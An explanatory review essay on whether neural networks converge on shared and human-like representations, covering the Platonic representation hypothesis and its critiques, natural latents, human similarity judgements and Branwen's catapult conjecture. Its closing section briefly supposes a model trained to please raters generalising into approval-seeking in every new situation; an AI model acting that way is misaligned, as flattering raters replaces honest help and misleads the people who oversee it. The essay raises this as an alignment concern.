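A network can fail to recover the process behind its data even when that process is simple. A marker moving along a line of five positions is far simpler than Othello, but the pretrained transformer often gave different answers for the same position. Every network did worse as the number of positions rose from two to five. The LSTM scored higher, which suggests that architecture matters. This may be because an LSTM updates a summary after each move, which suits a marker that moves one step at a time.

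Scale doesn't separate the successes from the failures either. The belief experiments succeeded with tiny transformers, while the orbit network failed after training on 20 billion tokens. When Liu and colleagues simplified the orbit problem to a one-dimensional wave, using fewer bins improved the network's map of positions far more than using longer token vectors. More data also helped, though with diminishing returns. Zhang, Chen and Chen's theorems contain no condition on the number of parameters. None of these experiments compared transfer across networks of very different sizes trained on the same data, so they don't show whether a much larger network would do better.

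## Whether networks converge on each other and on human concepts

The experiments on recovering a process used data with a known source. Nobody knows the true variables behind web text or photographs, so researchers test large models indirectly, by checking whether separately trained networks develop similar representations. Their representations should be similar if one description of the world is simpler than all the others and training favours simple descriptions.

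Networks that agree with each other may not share human concepts, so their similarity to people needs separate evidence. For example, two networks that predict the bouncing ball could both store its last two heights. They would agree perfectly, but neither would have a separate variable for velocity, which a person would think of.

### How alike vision and language models are

Huh and colleagues expect networks to converge even when they learn from different kinds of data. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners who see only the shadows of real things on a cave wall. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same events, and more capable networks come closer to representing the events themselves.

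Huh and colleagues compared a vision model with a language model by checking which inputs each treats as similar. They couldn't compare the models unit by unit, because the units have no common order or meaning. They used photographs from Wikipedia and their captions. For each pair, they found the ten other photographs with the closest activations in the vision model and the ten other captions with the closest activations in the language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. With 1,024 pairs, unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01, and models whose lists always matched would score 1.

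Better language models had higher scores, but the scores reached only 0.16. That is 16 times the chance level, but it means the two models agree on fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference. More detailed captions raised the scores, which is expected if part of the gap comes from what captions leave out. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did.

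Huh and colleagues propose three pressures towards convergence:

1. *More tasks.* Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so networks with broader training have fewer options.
2. *More capacity.* If a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it.
3. *Simplicity bias.* Among the solutions that remain, training finds a simple one, and larger networks have the stronger bias.

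The claim that training on many tasks pushes networks toward a shared representation is the easiest to defend, and it agrees with the theory in which such a representation helps only when a network has many tasks. The claim that simplicity bias grows with size is weaker, since several measures of dimension stay flat or rise as networks grow. Simplicity also depends on the architecture, as in the example of photographs with shuffled pixels, so networks with different architectures could each find their simplest solution without converging.

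Two training runs of the same network can represent the same inputs differently, even if their outputs match. For example, a network can multiply a feature by 3 in an early layer and divide it by 3 in the last one. Its outputs stay the same, but inputs that differ only in that feature are three times as far apart in the activations between those layers. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed this freedom in a linear autoencoder, a network without activation functions that turns its input into features and then reconstructs the input from them. If training takes very small steps, the starting weights determine how much each feature is stretched. More data doesn't remove the resulting difference between runs, but weight decay does.

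This is a precise case in which a pressure towards small weights makes separate runs converge, but network size plays no part in it. Shi and colleagues also report that several of their predictions failed in ordinary trained networks, which don't meet the theorem's assumptions.

### Chance agreement in larger networks

Alignment scores can rise with network size even when real agreement does not. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways this happens. Both affect centred kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used measure that compares similarities between all pairs of inputs instead of only nearest neighbours.

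The first comes from width. For $n$ inputs whose pairing someone has shuffled, so that nothing real connects the two networks, the average CKA is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_A\,\mathrm{PR}_B}}{n-1}$$

where $\mathrm{PR}$ is each network's participation ratio, the measure of how many directions its activations spread over. With 1,024 inputs, two networks that each use 100 directions score about 0.10 by chance, and two that use 400 score about 0.39. Wider networks can therefore look more alike simply because they use more dimensions.

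The second comes from depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so a close match by chance is more likely between the deeper networks.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions many times and finding the best match across layers after each shuffle. They use a high percentile of the resulting scores as a threshold $\tau$, then rescale the real score $s$ to $(s - \tau)/(1 - \tau)$, or to zero if $s$ is below $\tau$. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85.

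They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but that there is little evidence of convergence on the overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis and describe it as a refinement of the Platonic one. A correlation of 0.45 is well above zero, so "little evidence" seems fairer than "no convergence".

Shi and colleagues argue that the correction can itself remove a real trend. The threshold tends to come from the layers with the most dimensions, which need not be the layers that match best. In this made-up example, the larger model has a higher score but also one layer with an unusually high chance level:

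| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Best score over all layers | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Threshold over all layers | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Corrected score | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Threshold for the best-matching layers alone | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Score corrected with that threshold | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The first correction reverses the trend, while the second preserves it. The second can also mislead if someone picks the layers after seeing the scores, because lucky matches become a problem again. Shi and colleagues therefore also compared models at middle and final layers fixed in advance. For the LLaMA-1 family, correcting the best match had changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. At the fixed layers, the corrected trend kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

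Networks may also disagree about distances while agreeing about everything that matters for finding neighbours. Shi and colleagues analysed two networks that learn from the same examples of which items occur together, but with different training objectives. In their idealised model, if the first network places two items at squared distance $D$, the second places them at

$$2\left(1 - e^{-D/2t}\right)$$

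where $t$ is a constant in the process that generates the data. With $t = 0.5$, squared distances of 1 and 4 become 1.26 and 1.96. Taking square roots, the second pair is twice as far apart as the first in one network and only about 1.25 times as far apart in the other. Both networks still rank every pair in the same order, so they have identical neighbours but a CKA below 1. A low CKA can therefore reflect the choice of objective instead of a different picture of the world.

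Another attempt to defend global convergence used minimum spanning trees, but their overlap again mostly measures which inputs are nearest neighbours. A minimum spanning tree connects all the inputs using the smallest total length of links, so it seems to describe the layout as a whole. You et al. found that the trees of different models also grow more alike. But every such tree must contain the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi et al. found that these links make up about 88% of the tree links that vision and language models share.

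### Agreement on cars, disagreement on which car

In a set of only 1,024 photographs, the nearest neighbours are poor matches. If only two of them show cars, each will probably be the other's nearest neighbour in any reasonable model. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with far more candidates, comparing the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA. The average cosine similarity between a caption and its nearest neighbour, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.50 in the original set and 0.76 with a million candidates.

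The vision and language models agreed less when a larger pool of candidates provided better neighbours. The overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. For the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Koepke and colleagues give an example in which both models make sensible but different choices. Given a photograph of a car, the vision model finds another car in the same pose, and the language model finds a caption about the same model of car.

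Part of the fall in agreement comes from the measure, because looking at only the ten nearest neighbours tests much finer distinctions in a larger set. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,024 items, but fewer than one in a million of 15 million. When Koepke and colleagues always used the nearest 1%, agreement stayed stable. Shi and colleagues treat this as a change of scale that doesn't contradict the original result. But pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept agreeing as the set grew, so finer distinctions don't make agreement impossible, and the disagreement is specific to comparing images with text.

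This also changes how to interpret the Aristotelian result, because Gröger and colleagues used the original 1,024 pairs. Their "local" neighbourhoods were the nearest 1% of the data and probably reflect broad categories. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models represent the same kinds of things but organise the variation within each kind differently.

They also found that the link between agreement and language-model quality was weaker in the larger set, and that agreement levelled off for recent models even in the original set. The original set gave each image only one caption, and allowing several valid captions per image reduced the overlap further. The hypothesis predicted that agreement would keep growing as models improved, so the levelling-off is more direct evidence against it than the low scores are.

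### Translating between models without a dictionary

The strongest evidence of convergence comes from models that all process text. Text encoders turn a passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that learns to translate one encoder's embeddings into another's without training on any passage embedded by both.

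Embeddings can be translated between two encoders without matched examples for the same reason that someone can match two unlabelled maps of the same towns, even if one map is rotated. The maps line up in only one way if the towns are irregularly spaced, but in four ways if the towns stand at the corners of a square and only rotations are allowed. Translation therefore requires the two encoders' embeddings to have nearly the same shape, and that shape must be irregular.

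In two of the translations, the correct embedding was the closest of thousands of candidates to vec2vec's output for 99% and 95% of passages. A baseline that also had no matched examples never identified the correct embedding, although its output had an average cosine similarity of 0.70 and 0.85 with it. Identifying the passage is a much harder test than reaching a high similarity, which can come from what all embeddings in a space share.

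The result shows more detailed agreement than the overlap between images and captions does. It also fits Koepke and colleagues' finding that models trained on the same kind of data keep agreeing at finer scales. But text encoders learn from similar text, often with similar architectures and objectives, which may be why they agree. Similar training may also explain the weight directions that many fine-tuned models share.

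*The Concept of Representation in ML* makes a more basic objection, that apparent alignment may come from random or spurious correlations. Shuffling the captions controls for random correlations, and neighbour overlap survives that control. Shuffling doesn't control for correlations that are real in the data but misleading about the world. If most photographs of cows and sheep show fields, and most captions mention the fields, a vision model and a language model could both place cows near sheep because of the fields. Comparing the two models would not reveal that they had converged on a shortcut.

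### When two learners must share a variable

Measured similarity doesn't explain why two learners should end up with the same variables. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove conditions under which one learner can be certain that its variable is also present in another's model. Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, observe the same two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The theorem needs three conditions:

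1. *Agreement.* Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in $X_1$ and $X_2$.
2. *Mediation.* Each learner's latent variable accounts for the whole connection between the two parts. Once its value is known, $X_1$ says nothing more about $X_2$.
3. *Redundancy.* The value of Alice's latent variable can be worked out from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

Alice's variable is then a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob chose. Each part determines Alice's variable on its own, so the parts share the information in it. Bob's variable accounts for everything the parts share, so it must contain that information too. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a natural latent.

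Temperature is the main example. In a container of gas at equilibrium, any reasonably large region gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, which is redundancy. Once the temperature is known, the positions and speeds of molecules in one region give almost no information about those in a distant region, which is mediation. Anyone who predicts both regions equally well must therefore have a model from which the temperature can be calculated.

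No weaker conditions would give Alice the same certainty. Bob could use all of $X_1$ as his latent variable, because $X_1$ trivially accounts for its own connection with $X_2$. Alice's variable must then be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also use $X_2$, so Alice's variable must be a function of $X_2$ too, as the redundancy condition requires.

The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and records whether heads or tails was more common in the first batch. The second batch predicts what she recorded almost perfectly, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The two batches are related only through the bias, so the theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most twice that uncertainty, or about 0.12 bits.

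Natural latents don't always exist. In the earlier Gaussian case, where $Y$ is $X$ plus independent noise, only a constant can be calculated exactly from $X$ alone and also from $Y$ alone, and a constant can't explain the dependence between them. The theorem therefore doesn't provide an exact variable that two learners must share here. It also doesn't determine the direction of causation. For example, a ball's height and its shadow's height both determine the same number, whichever causes the other.

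Even where a natural latent exists, the theorem determines only the information it carries. The ball's last two heights hold the same information as its position and velocity, so a learner that uses either pair meets the same conditions. Bob's variable can also contain any amount of extra information. A model that memorised every molecule in one region contains the temperature only in the sense that someone could calculate it.

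Compression might remove the extra material. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the whole connection between the two parts, so a system that can carry only limited information from one part to the other would benefit from using it. Wentworth and Lorell offer this as an unproven intuition about why different minds might share concepts. The argument also depends on training finding the compressed solution.

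The theorem suggests why vision and language models might agree only coarsely. A photograph of a car and its caption both show that there is a car, so this information is redundant. Only the photograph shows the car's exact pose, and perhaps only the caption gives its model year. This gives a reason to expect the two models to share the redundant information, but not the rest. That matches what Koepke and colleagues found, although nobody has tested whether the shared categories meet the theorem's conditions.

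### Similarity as people judge it

A network can resemble people in at least three ways. It might represent the same things as similar, divide them into the same categories, or make the same mistakes. A network can resemble people in one of these ways but not another. For example, it could sort every animal correctly and still rank penguins as the most typical birds.

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compares how people and networks judge similarity, using an odd-one-out task. People saw photographs of three different objects and chose the one that differed most from the other two. The study used 1.46 million of these choices, made by 5,301 people and covering 1,854 kinds of object. (A larger release, described in *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024), has 4.70 million choices by 12,340 people.) For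 each network, the researchers found the two photographs whose activations had the highest cosine similarity and counted the third as the network's choice.

Random choices match a person's answer a third of the time. Nobody could match more than about 67% of answers, because people disagree. Given a cat, a dog and a candelabra, most people would pick the candelabra as the odd one out, but a knife, a table and a candelabra have no obvious odd one out.

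The correlation between a network's accuracy on ImageNet and its agreement with people on this task was only 0.099. Network size and architecture had almost no effect on agreement, while the training objective and data had much more. Networks trained on larger and more varied data sets, or on images paired with text, agreed with people better than those trained on ImageNet alone.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also built an odd-one-out test in which two images came from the same broad category and the third didn't. ImageNet accuracy predicted performance on that test well, so the weak correlation with human judgements doesn't mean that better classifiers fail to group objects sensibly. People evidently use more than category membership when they judge similarity.

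Much of the missing agreement arose because the networks gave the wrong weights to features they already represented. Suppose a network describes each image by two numbers, one for whether it shows an animal and one for how bright it is, and gives too much weight to brightness. A white cat is $(1, 2)$, a black dog is $(1, -2)$ and a white candle is $(-1, 2)$. The cat and the candle have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and the cat and the dog have −0.6, so the dog is the odd one out. Multiplying the first number by 4 swaps the two similarities and makes the candle the odd one out, as most people would say.

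Muttenthaler and colleagues learned this kind of adjustment from human choices, using a single linear transformation for each network. The transformation substantially improved agreement with human judgements on held-out photographs and on two other data sets in which people had arranged images on a screen by similarity. Concepts related to food and animals were easy to recover from the networks this way, but those related to royalty or sport were not.

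This result is mixed for the premise about human concepts. People can recognise many of a network's variables after a simple translation, but that translation had to come from human judgements. So training on images alone did not produce the emphasis that people place on these variables, and neither did scaling up within ImageNet.

Muttenthaler and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained on ImageNet made very different errors from people and relied more on texture and less on shape. In that work, networks trained on more data made errors more like people's. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network, cause the most extreme errors that people don't share.

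### Categories and how tightly they compress

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared language models with human judgments from three classic psychology experiments of the 1970s. People in those experiments rated how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories, such as how good an example of furniture a chair is. The researchers took embeddings of the same words from more than 40 models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters. They grouped the embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories, using k-means, which forms tight clusters.

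The clusters agreed fairly well with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the average was about 0.45 for the models' input embeddings and 0.55 for their best layers. Size again mattered little. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times larger.

Agreement within categories was much weaker. People find a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, and Shani and colleagues tested whether the embedding of "robin" was also closer to that of "bird". The correlation with human ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that generate text. These figures come from input embeddings, which represent a word before the model has processed any context, so they may understate how well the full model captures typicality. But the layers that best separated the categories matched human typicality ratings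 even less closely.

Shani and colleagues also conclude that language models compress their concepts more aggressively than people do. They score a set of categories $C$ by adding two quantities:

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta \cdot \text{distortion}$$

The first term is the mutual information between an item and its category, as in the information bottleneck. The second, distortion, is the average squared distance between a word's embedding and the centre of its group. With $\beta = 1$, the models' clusters always scored lower than the human categories, so they are more efficient by this measure. Shani and colleagues suggest that people keep less compact concepts because these are more useful for flexible reasoning.

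The method nearly guarantees this result. K-means looks for the groups with the lowest distortion, so it minimises one of the two quantities in the score. Suppose four words lie at 0, 1, 5 and 6 along a line in a model's embedding. People group 0 with 5 and 1 with 6, while k-means groups 0 with 1 and 5 with 6. Both groupings reveal 1 bit, but the human groups have a distortion of 6.25 and the k-means groups have a distortion of 0.25. People's categories could match the k-means score only if they were also the tightest clusters in the model's embedding.

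A fairer comparison would also score both groupings in a space built from human similarity judgements, where the human categories might well be the more compact ones. The published result shows that human categories are not the tightest clusters in the models' embeddings, which the agreement of 0.55 already implied. It is still unknown whether people compress less than language models.

The score also did not correlate significantly with performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (correlation −0.20). How compactly a model clusters words is therefore a poor measure of how well it compresses text, which is what training optimises.

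### Concepts that were already in the data

Language models may agree with people because people used their own categories when they wrote the training text. Sentences about robins resemble sentences about sparrows partly because the writers thought of both as birds. A model could learn the category from the writing even if it had no tendency to find it in the world.

Shani and colleagues' results support this explanation. Word2Vec and GloVe, simple methods from the 2010s that learn from which words occur near each other, matched human categories about as well as some modern language models did at their best layers. The categories must therefore be easy to extract from word use alone. Finding them in a language model shows that it has learned how people write, but gives little evidence about whether compressing other kinds of data would produce the same concepts.

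Networks that learn from images without captions, such as DINOv2, provide a better test. DINOv2's coarse neighbourhoods still match those of language models far more often than chance, so photographs contain at least some of the broad categories that people use in text. The finer distinctions differ, which suggests that much of the detailed structure of a language model's concepts comes from language.

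Colour offers a more specific test. Huh and colleagues derived one of their colour layouts from photographs alone, so language can't explain its resemblance to human perception. But cameras are designed to record red, green and blue to suit human vision. A camera that also recorded ultraviolet light, which bees can see, would produce photographs with different colour statistics.

Photographs also reflect other human choices. People point cameras at things they find interesting, usually things they have names for, and place them near the centre of the frame. Muttenthaler and colleagues' test uses only objects with a common English name, so it could not detect a network that uses categories English has no word for. They found that image-and-text models agree better with people, which is consistent with an effect of language. However, models trained on larger sets of labelled images also agreed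 better, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of language from that of the amount and variety of data.

Models trained on human text may partly converge on human concepts for a reason that has little to do with simplicity. These models have to predict what people write, which depends partly on people's concepts. A model that recovered the process generating the text would therefore need to represent those concepts. This argument does not apply to networks trained on protein sequences or raw sensor readings, because people's word choices did not help produce those data.

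## The conjecture that far larger models would generalise like people

Networks still differ from people in which objects they treat as alike and in the mistakes they make. Gwern Branwen thinks that size and training method explain much of the difference. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, which he began in 2024 and revised in 2025, he proposes training a language model of perhaps 100 trillion parameters on very little text. He calls the proposal speculative and gives his confidence in it as "unlikely". His argument has four premises:

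1. *Present models stop at a nearby solution.* Their mixture of memorised detail and shortcuts works on common questions and fails on rare ones.
2. *Brains have more parameters and less data.* Branwen puts the brain very loosely at 100 trillion parameters, against less than 0.2 trillion for the 2020 language model GPT-3. People also meet far less text and forget most of it.
3. *A much larger model could leave the nearby solution.* Its spare parameters would provide smooth routes to distant solutions, and a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls would push it along them.
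4. *It would end at a simpler solution that generalises as people do.* It would recall little of its training text and perform poorly until late in training.

One objection to the comparison with brains is that people also take in a huge stream of sights and sounds. Branwen replies that most of this stream is predictable, and that deaf and blind people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. But extra parameters needn't be the reason people learn from so little. Evolution could have given brains a starting structure that suits the world, much as a convolutional network's structure suits photographs. Branwen points out that nobody has found a special learning rule or a major genetic change that sets human brains apart. That makes a uniquely human design less likely, but people could still share useful biases with other animals.

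The training text would be about 100 million words, filtered for variety so that memorising helps as little as possible. A model with 100 trillion parameters would have a million parameters per word. The small data set would keep the computing manageable. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, twelve passes over 100 million tokens take about as much computing as training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. But the weights alone would fill 200 terabytes at 16 bits each, and grokking can take thousands of passes.

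### What a high learning rate does

The "catapult" is an effect that Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, worked out exactly for a simple network. It has one hidden layer of $n$ units, no activation functions, and a single training example with input 1 and correct output 0. If $u$ and $v$ are its two layers of weights, its output is $f = u \cdot v/\sqrt{n}$, its loss is $f^2/2$, and $\lambda = (\lVert u\rVert^2 + \lVert v\rVert^2)/n$ measures the curvature of the loss. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

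$$f_{t+1} = f_t - \eta\lambda_t f_t + \frac{\eta^2 f_t^3}{n}, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t - \eta\,(4 - \eta\lambda_t)\,\frac{f_t^2}{n}$$

While $f^2$ is much smaller than $n$, the curvature hardly changes and each step multiplies the output by about $1 - \eta\lambda$. If $\eta$ is below $2/\lambda$, the output shrinks. If $\eta$ is above $2/\lambda$, each step overshoots zero and the output grows. Eventually $f^2/n$ is large enough to matter, and the second equation lowers the curvature until the output can shrink again. With $n = 1{,}000$, a starting curvature of 2 and a learning rate of 1.5, a run looks like this:

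| Step | Output | Loss | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 14.1 | 99 | 1.87 |
| 5 | −19.2 | 185 | 1.52 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 37 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.17 |

The loss then falls to zero and the curvature settles near 0.12. With a learning rate of 0.5, the output is almost zero after one step and the curvature stays near 2. Training diverges at learning rates above 2.

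Lewkowycz and colleagues found the same pattern in deep networks with activation functions. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images reached its best test accuracy at learning rates in the catapult range. The threshold becomes sharper as networks get wider, according to *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023).

The catapult effect only partly supports Branwen's conjecture. In the worked example, training at either learning rate produces a network that outputs zero for every input, so the catapult reaches a flatter minimum without finding a different function. The effect also occurs within roughly the first 100 steps, whereas Branwen's conjecture requires a model to escape from a solution it has already memorised. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) found catapults in linear classifiers too, but said the effect of large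 learning rates on nonlinear networks was theoretically unclear.

Branwen bases the rest of the mechanism on cyclical learning rates, which make the loss jump and then fall to new lows, and on grokking, which usually depended on weight decay. Nobody has shown that these two phenomena and the first part of the mechanism are the same process.

### Why robustness might need more parameters

Adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that fool networks, can combine the effects of many tiny changes. Suppose a network scores a picture by a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, each between 0 and 1, with weights of 0.01 or −0.01, and answers "cat" if the score is positive. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score reduces it by 1. A person would hardly notice, but the network's answer could change from "cat" to something else even if the original score was well above zero.

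The Lipschitz constant $L$ measures this sensitivity as the largest change in a network's output per unit of distance between inputs. If the network outputs 1 for a picture of a cat and its answer changes at 0, any altered picture that changes the answer must be at least a distance of $1/L$ from the original.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting data smoothly takes many more parameters than fitting alone. Suppose there are $n$ examples with $d$ dimensions each, and the labels contain random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If a network with $p$ parameters has a mean squared training error of $\sigma^2 - \epsilon$ or less, then with high probability, leaving out constants and logarithms,

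$$L \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Fitting $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions takes about $n$ parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$. With 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, $\sqrt{nd/p}$ is 10 for a network with $p = 10{,}000$ parameters and 1 for a network with a million.

The proof is another counting argument. In many dimensions, isoperimetry implies that a smooth function has nearly the same value for most inputs. The chance that one such function matches $n$ random labels of 1 and −1 is therefore at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can compute roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the theorem to other settings, including data in which each example depends on the one before.

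Bubeck and Sellke also made a "highly speculative" estimate that a robust network for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. They used the full collection of 14 million images and assumed an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the pixel count. Networks trained to be robust on ImageNet at the time had between 100 million and 1 billion parameters. The result depends heavily on the dimension. They cite another estimate of the dimension, about 40, which would require only 560 million parameters, though they doubt that it suits their theorem.

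Branwen concludes that image networks are at least a hundred times too small, and that a model like GPT-3 might need 100 trillion parameters. His inference has several gaps:

- *The theorem gives a necessary condition.* A network with enough parameters may still learn a function that is easy to fool.
- *A robust function can be a lookup table.* Bubeck and Sellke show that about $nd$ parameters are enough by storing every example and surrounding it with a smooth bump. For the high-dimensional data they consider, nearly every new input lies outside all the bumps, so the function outputs zero there and has learned nothing general.
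- *The theorem applies to networks that fit noise.* Branwen's model would memorise little, so it could escape the condition at a much smaller size. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training early avoids the condition too.
- *Less data lowers the requirement.* The theorem counts training examples, and Branwen proposes using few. He wants a model that is large relative to language as a whole, which the theorem doesn't address.

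He also hopes to shrink the finished model. Bubeck and Sellke prove that distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, can't avoid their condition. Shrinking the model would therefore work only if the small version didn't fit the noise.

### What oversized models do with little text

The nearest experiments use far smaller models. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on repeated passes over 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, the loss on unseen text rose after too many passes, and the largest model did worse than one with 600 million parameters. When Kim and colleagues retuned the settings for each size, the loss fell steadily as models grew. The two largest models needed a weight decay of 3.2, about 30 times the usual value.

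They also trained ensembles, which average the raw scores of several independently trained models. Data efficiency here is the number of times more text the standard method would need to reach the same loss:

| Method | Estimated lowest loss | Data efficiency at that loss | Data efficiency of the best trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Single model, strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
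| Ensemble | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

The estimates for the last two methods extrapolate to infinitely large models, and the ensemble estimate also extrapolates to infinitely many models. The figures in the last column do not require extrapolating model size or number.

These results support two parts of the proposal: heavy regularisation lets a larger model get more from a small data set, and a large system can be shrunk afterwards. A single 300-million-parameter model trained partly on text from an ensemble of eight such models kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

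But there is no sign of a jump to a different kind of solution. For single models with $N$ billion parameters, Kim and colleagues fitted the curve

$$\text{loss} = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

This gives 3.47 for 1.4 billion parameters and 3.43 for 100 trillion, so a model about 70,000 times larger would gain almost nothing. The curve is based on only four model sizes, though, and Branwen predicts a sudden change, which no smooth curve could show. He would need other evidence that the change is coming.

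An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The gain came from combining imperfect models, not from finding one that had stopped memorising. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that each network tends to learn one of several useful features, and that separately trained networks learn different ones. Large ensembles worked best when each member trained for more passes over the data with less weight decay, and so overfitted more.

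Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a larger gain on a public benchmark that allows 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited computing, and ranks entries by their loss on unseen text. An ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, or 18 billion in total, matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, which is a tenfold gain in data efficiency. Each model in the ensemble had 18 parameters per training token, while Branwen's model would have around a million.

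Both projects mainly measured average loss on text like the training text. Branwen expects his model to do worse by such measures for much of its training and better on rare, hard problems, so neither project tests his main prediction. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) reports that the penalty for repeating data grows with the number of passes and the size of the model, and Branwen's proposal takes both to extremes. The compression account of shortcuts also implies that too little data favours a shortcut over a robust feature, so the filtering would have to remove shortcuts as well as repetition.

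In *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, Goedecke finds the idea worth trying but gives two pieces of evidence against it. BabyLM, a yearly contest to train a good language model on a small data set, has produced no leap in generalisation in four years, and a model with 9 billion parameters trained on limited data didn't produce one either. Goedecke expects Branwen to reply that these models were too small and perhaps trained too briefly. Branwen writes that there is essentially no research on language models with more than 10 trillion parameters, so that reply remains untested.

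### Tests that could count against it

Some of the weaknesses that motivate the proposal were found in models from 2024. Branwen wrote that even GPT-4 had not learned true arithmetic, and that there was no useful way to spend much more computation on a single hard problem. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, which Goedecke credits with a great leap in capability, so GPT-4's failures are poor evidence about the systems of 2026. Goedecke still thinks that current models make mistakes no equally capable person would make, but he gives no measurements. Branwen's claim that adversarial examples worked as well as ever also dates from 2024 and needs testing on current models.

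In his first proposed experiment, researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1% of arithmetic problems, such as sums with more digits than those in training, and compare how quickly different training methods improve on them. Suppose an ordinary method has an error rate of 40% that falls by a tenth with each doubling of computing, while a catapult method's error rate starts at 80% but falls by three tenths. After three doublings the error rates are 29% and 27%, so the catapult method is now slightly better.

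Researchers would then look inside the network for a valid algorithm, as they did with modular addition. This check matters more now that models can write out a calculation step by step, because a correct answer no longer shows that the network has a general method for adding without writing out the steps.

The second experiment trains small image networks on standard photographs and tests them on sketches, corrupted images and other collections chosen to cause errors. Branwen also suggests testing them on adversarial examples, based on the idea that networks fit individual training images by making small "dimples" in the boundaries between classes. If catapulting produced a boundary without dimples, even a small network might resist adversarial changes, which would be striking because size couldn't explain it.

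The conjecture would lose support if catapult methods never improved faster on hard problems, or if the networks still relied on collections of heuristics or remained as easy to fool. But Branwen warns that early runs may look like failures because of bugs, poor settings or too little training, and Goedecke expects a full-scale run to show no progress for weeks or months before it succeeds. Unless the size and training time are fixed in advance, a defender could explain away any failure.

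### Whether a simpler model would be understandable or moral

Branwen expects a catapulted model to be easier to interpret, because it would have replaced many heuristics with a core of algorithms. But even a huge reduction in effective dimension could leave too much for people to understand. If it fell from 100 trillion to 100 million, someone examining one dimension per second without a break would need more than three years, and would still have to work out how the dimensions interact.

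He also argues that better generalisation would help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably act as people intend. A current model might answer moral questions acceptably by combining memorised passages and associations, but this could fail in unfamiliar situations. He thinks a catapulted model trained on a lot of moral writing would learn the structure behind people's values and apply it as a mature adult does. He grants that this wouldn't solve alignment in general, but thinks it might make it possible to build a genuinely moral AI as a starting point.

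But a model can understand a value without acting on it. To predict a novel well, a model has to work out what the liars and murderers in it would do. Training could also reward a model for pleasing the people who rate its answers, and a model that generalised perfectly from this might seek their approval in every new situation. Moral writing may also lack a short underlying rule like the one for modular addition. People disagree about right and wrong, so a model that recovered the process behind their writing would represent many conflicting views, and something else would have to determine which ones it acted on.
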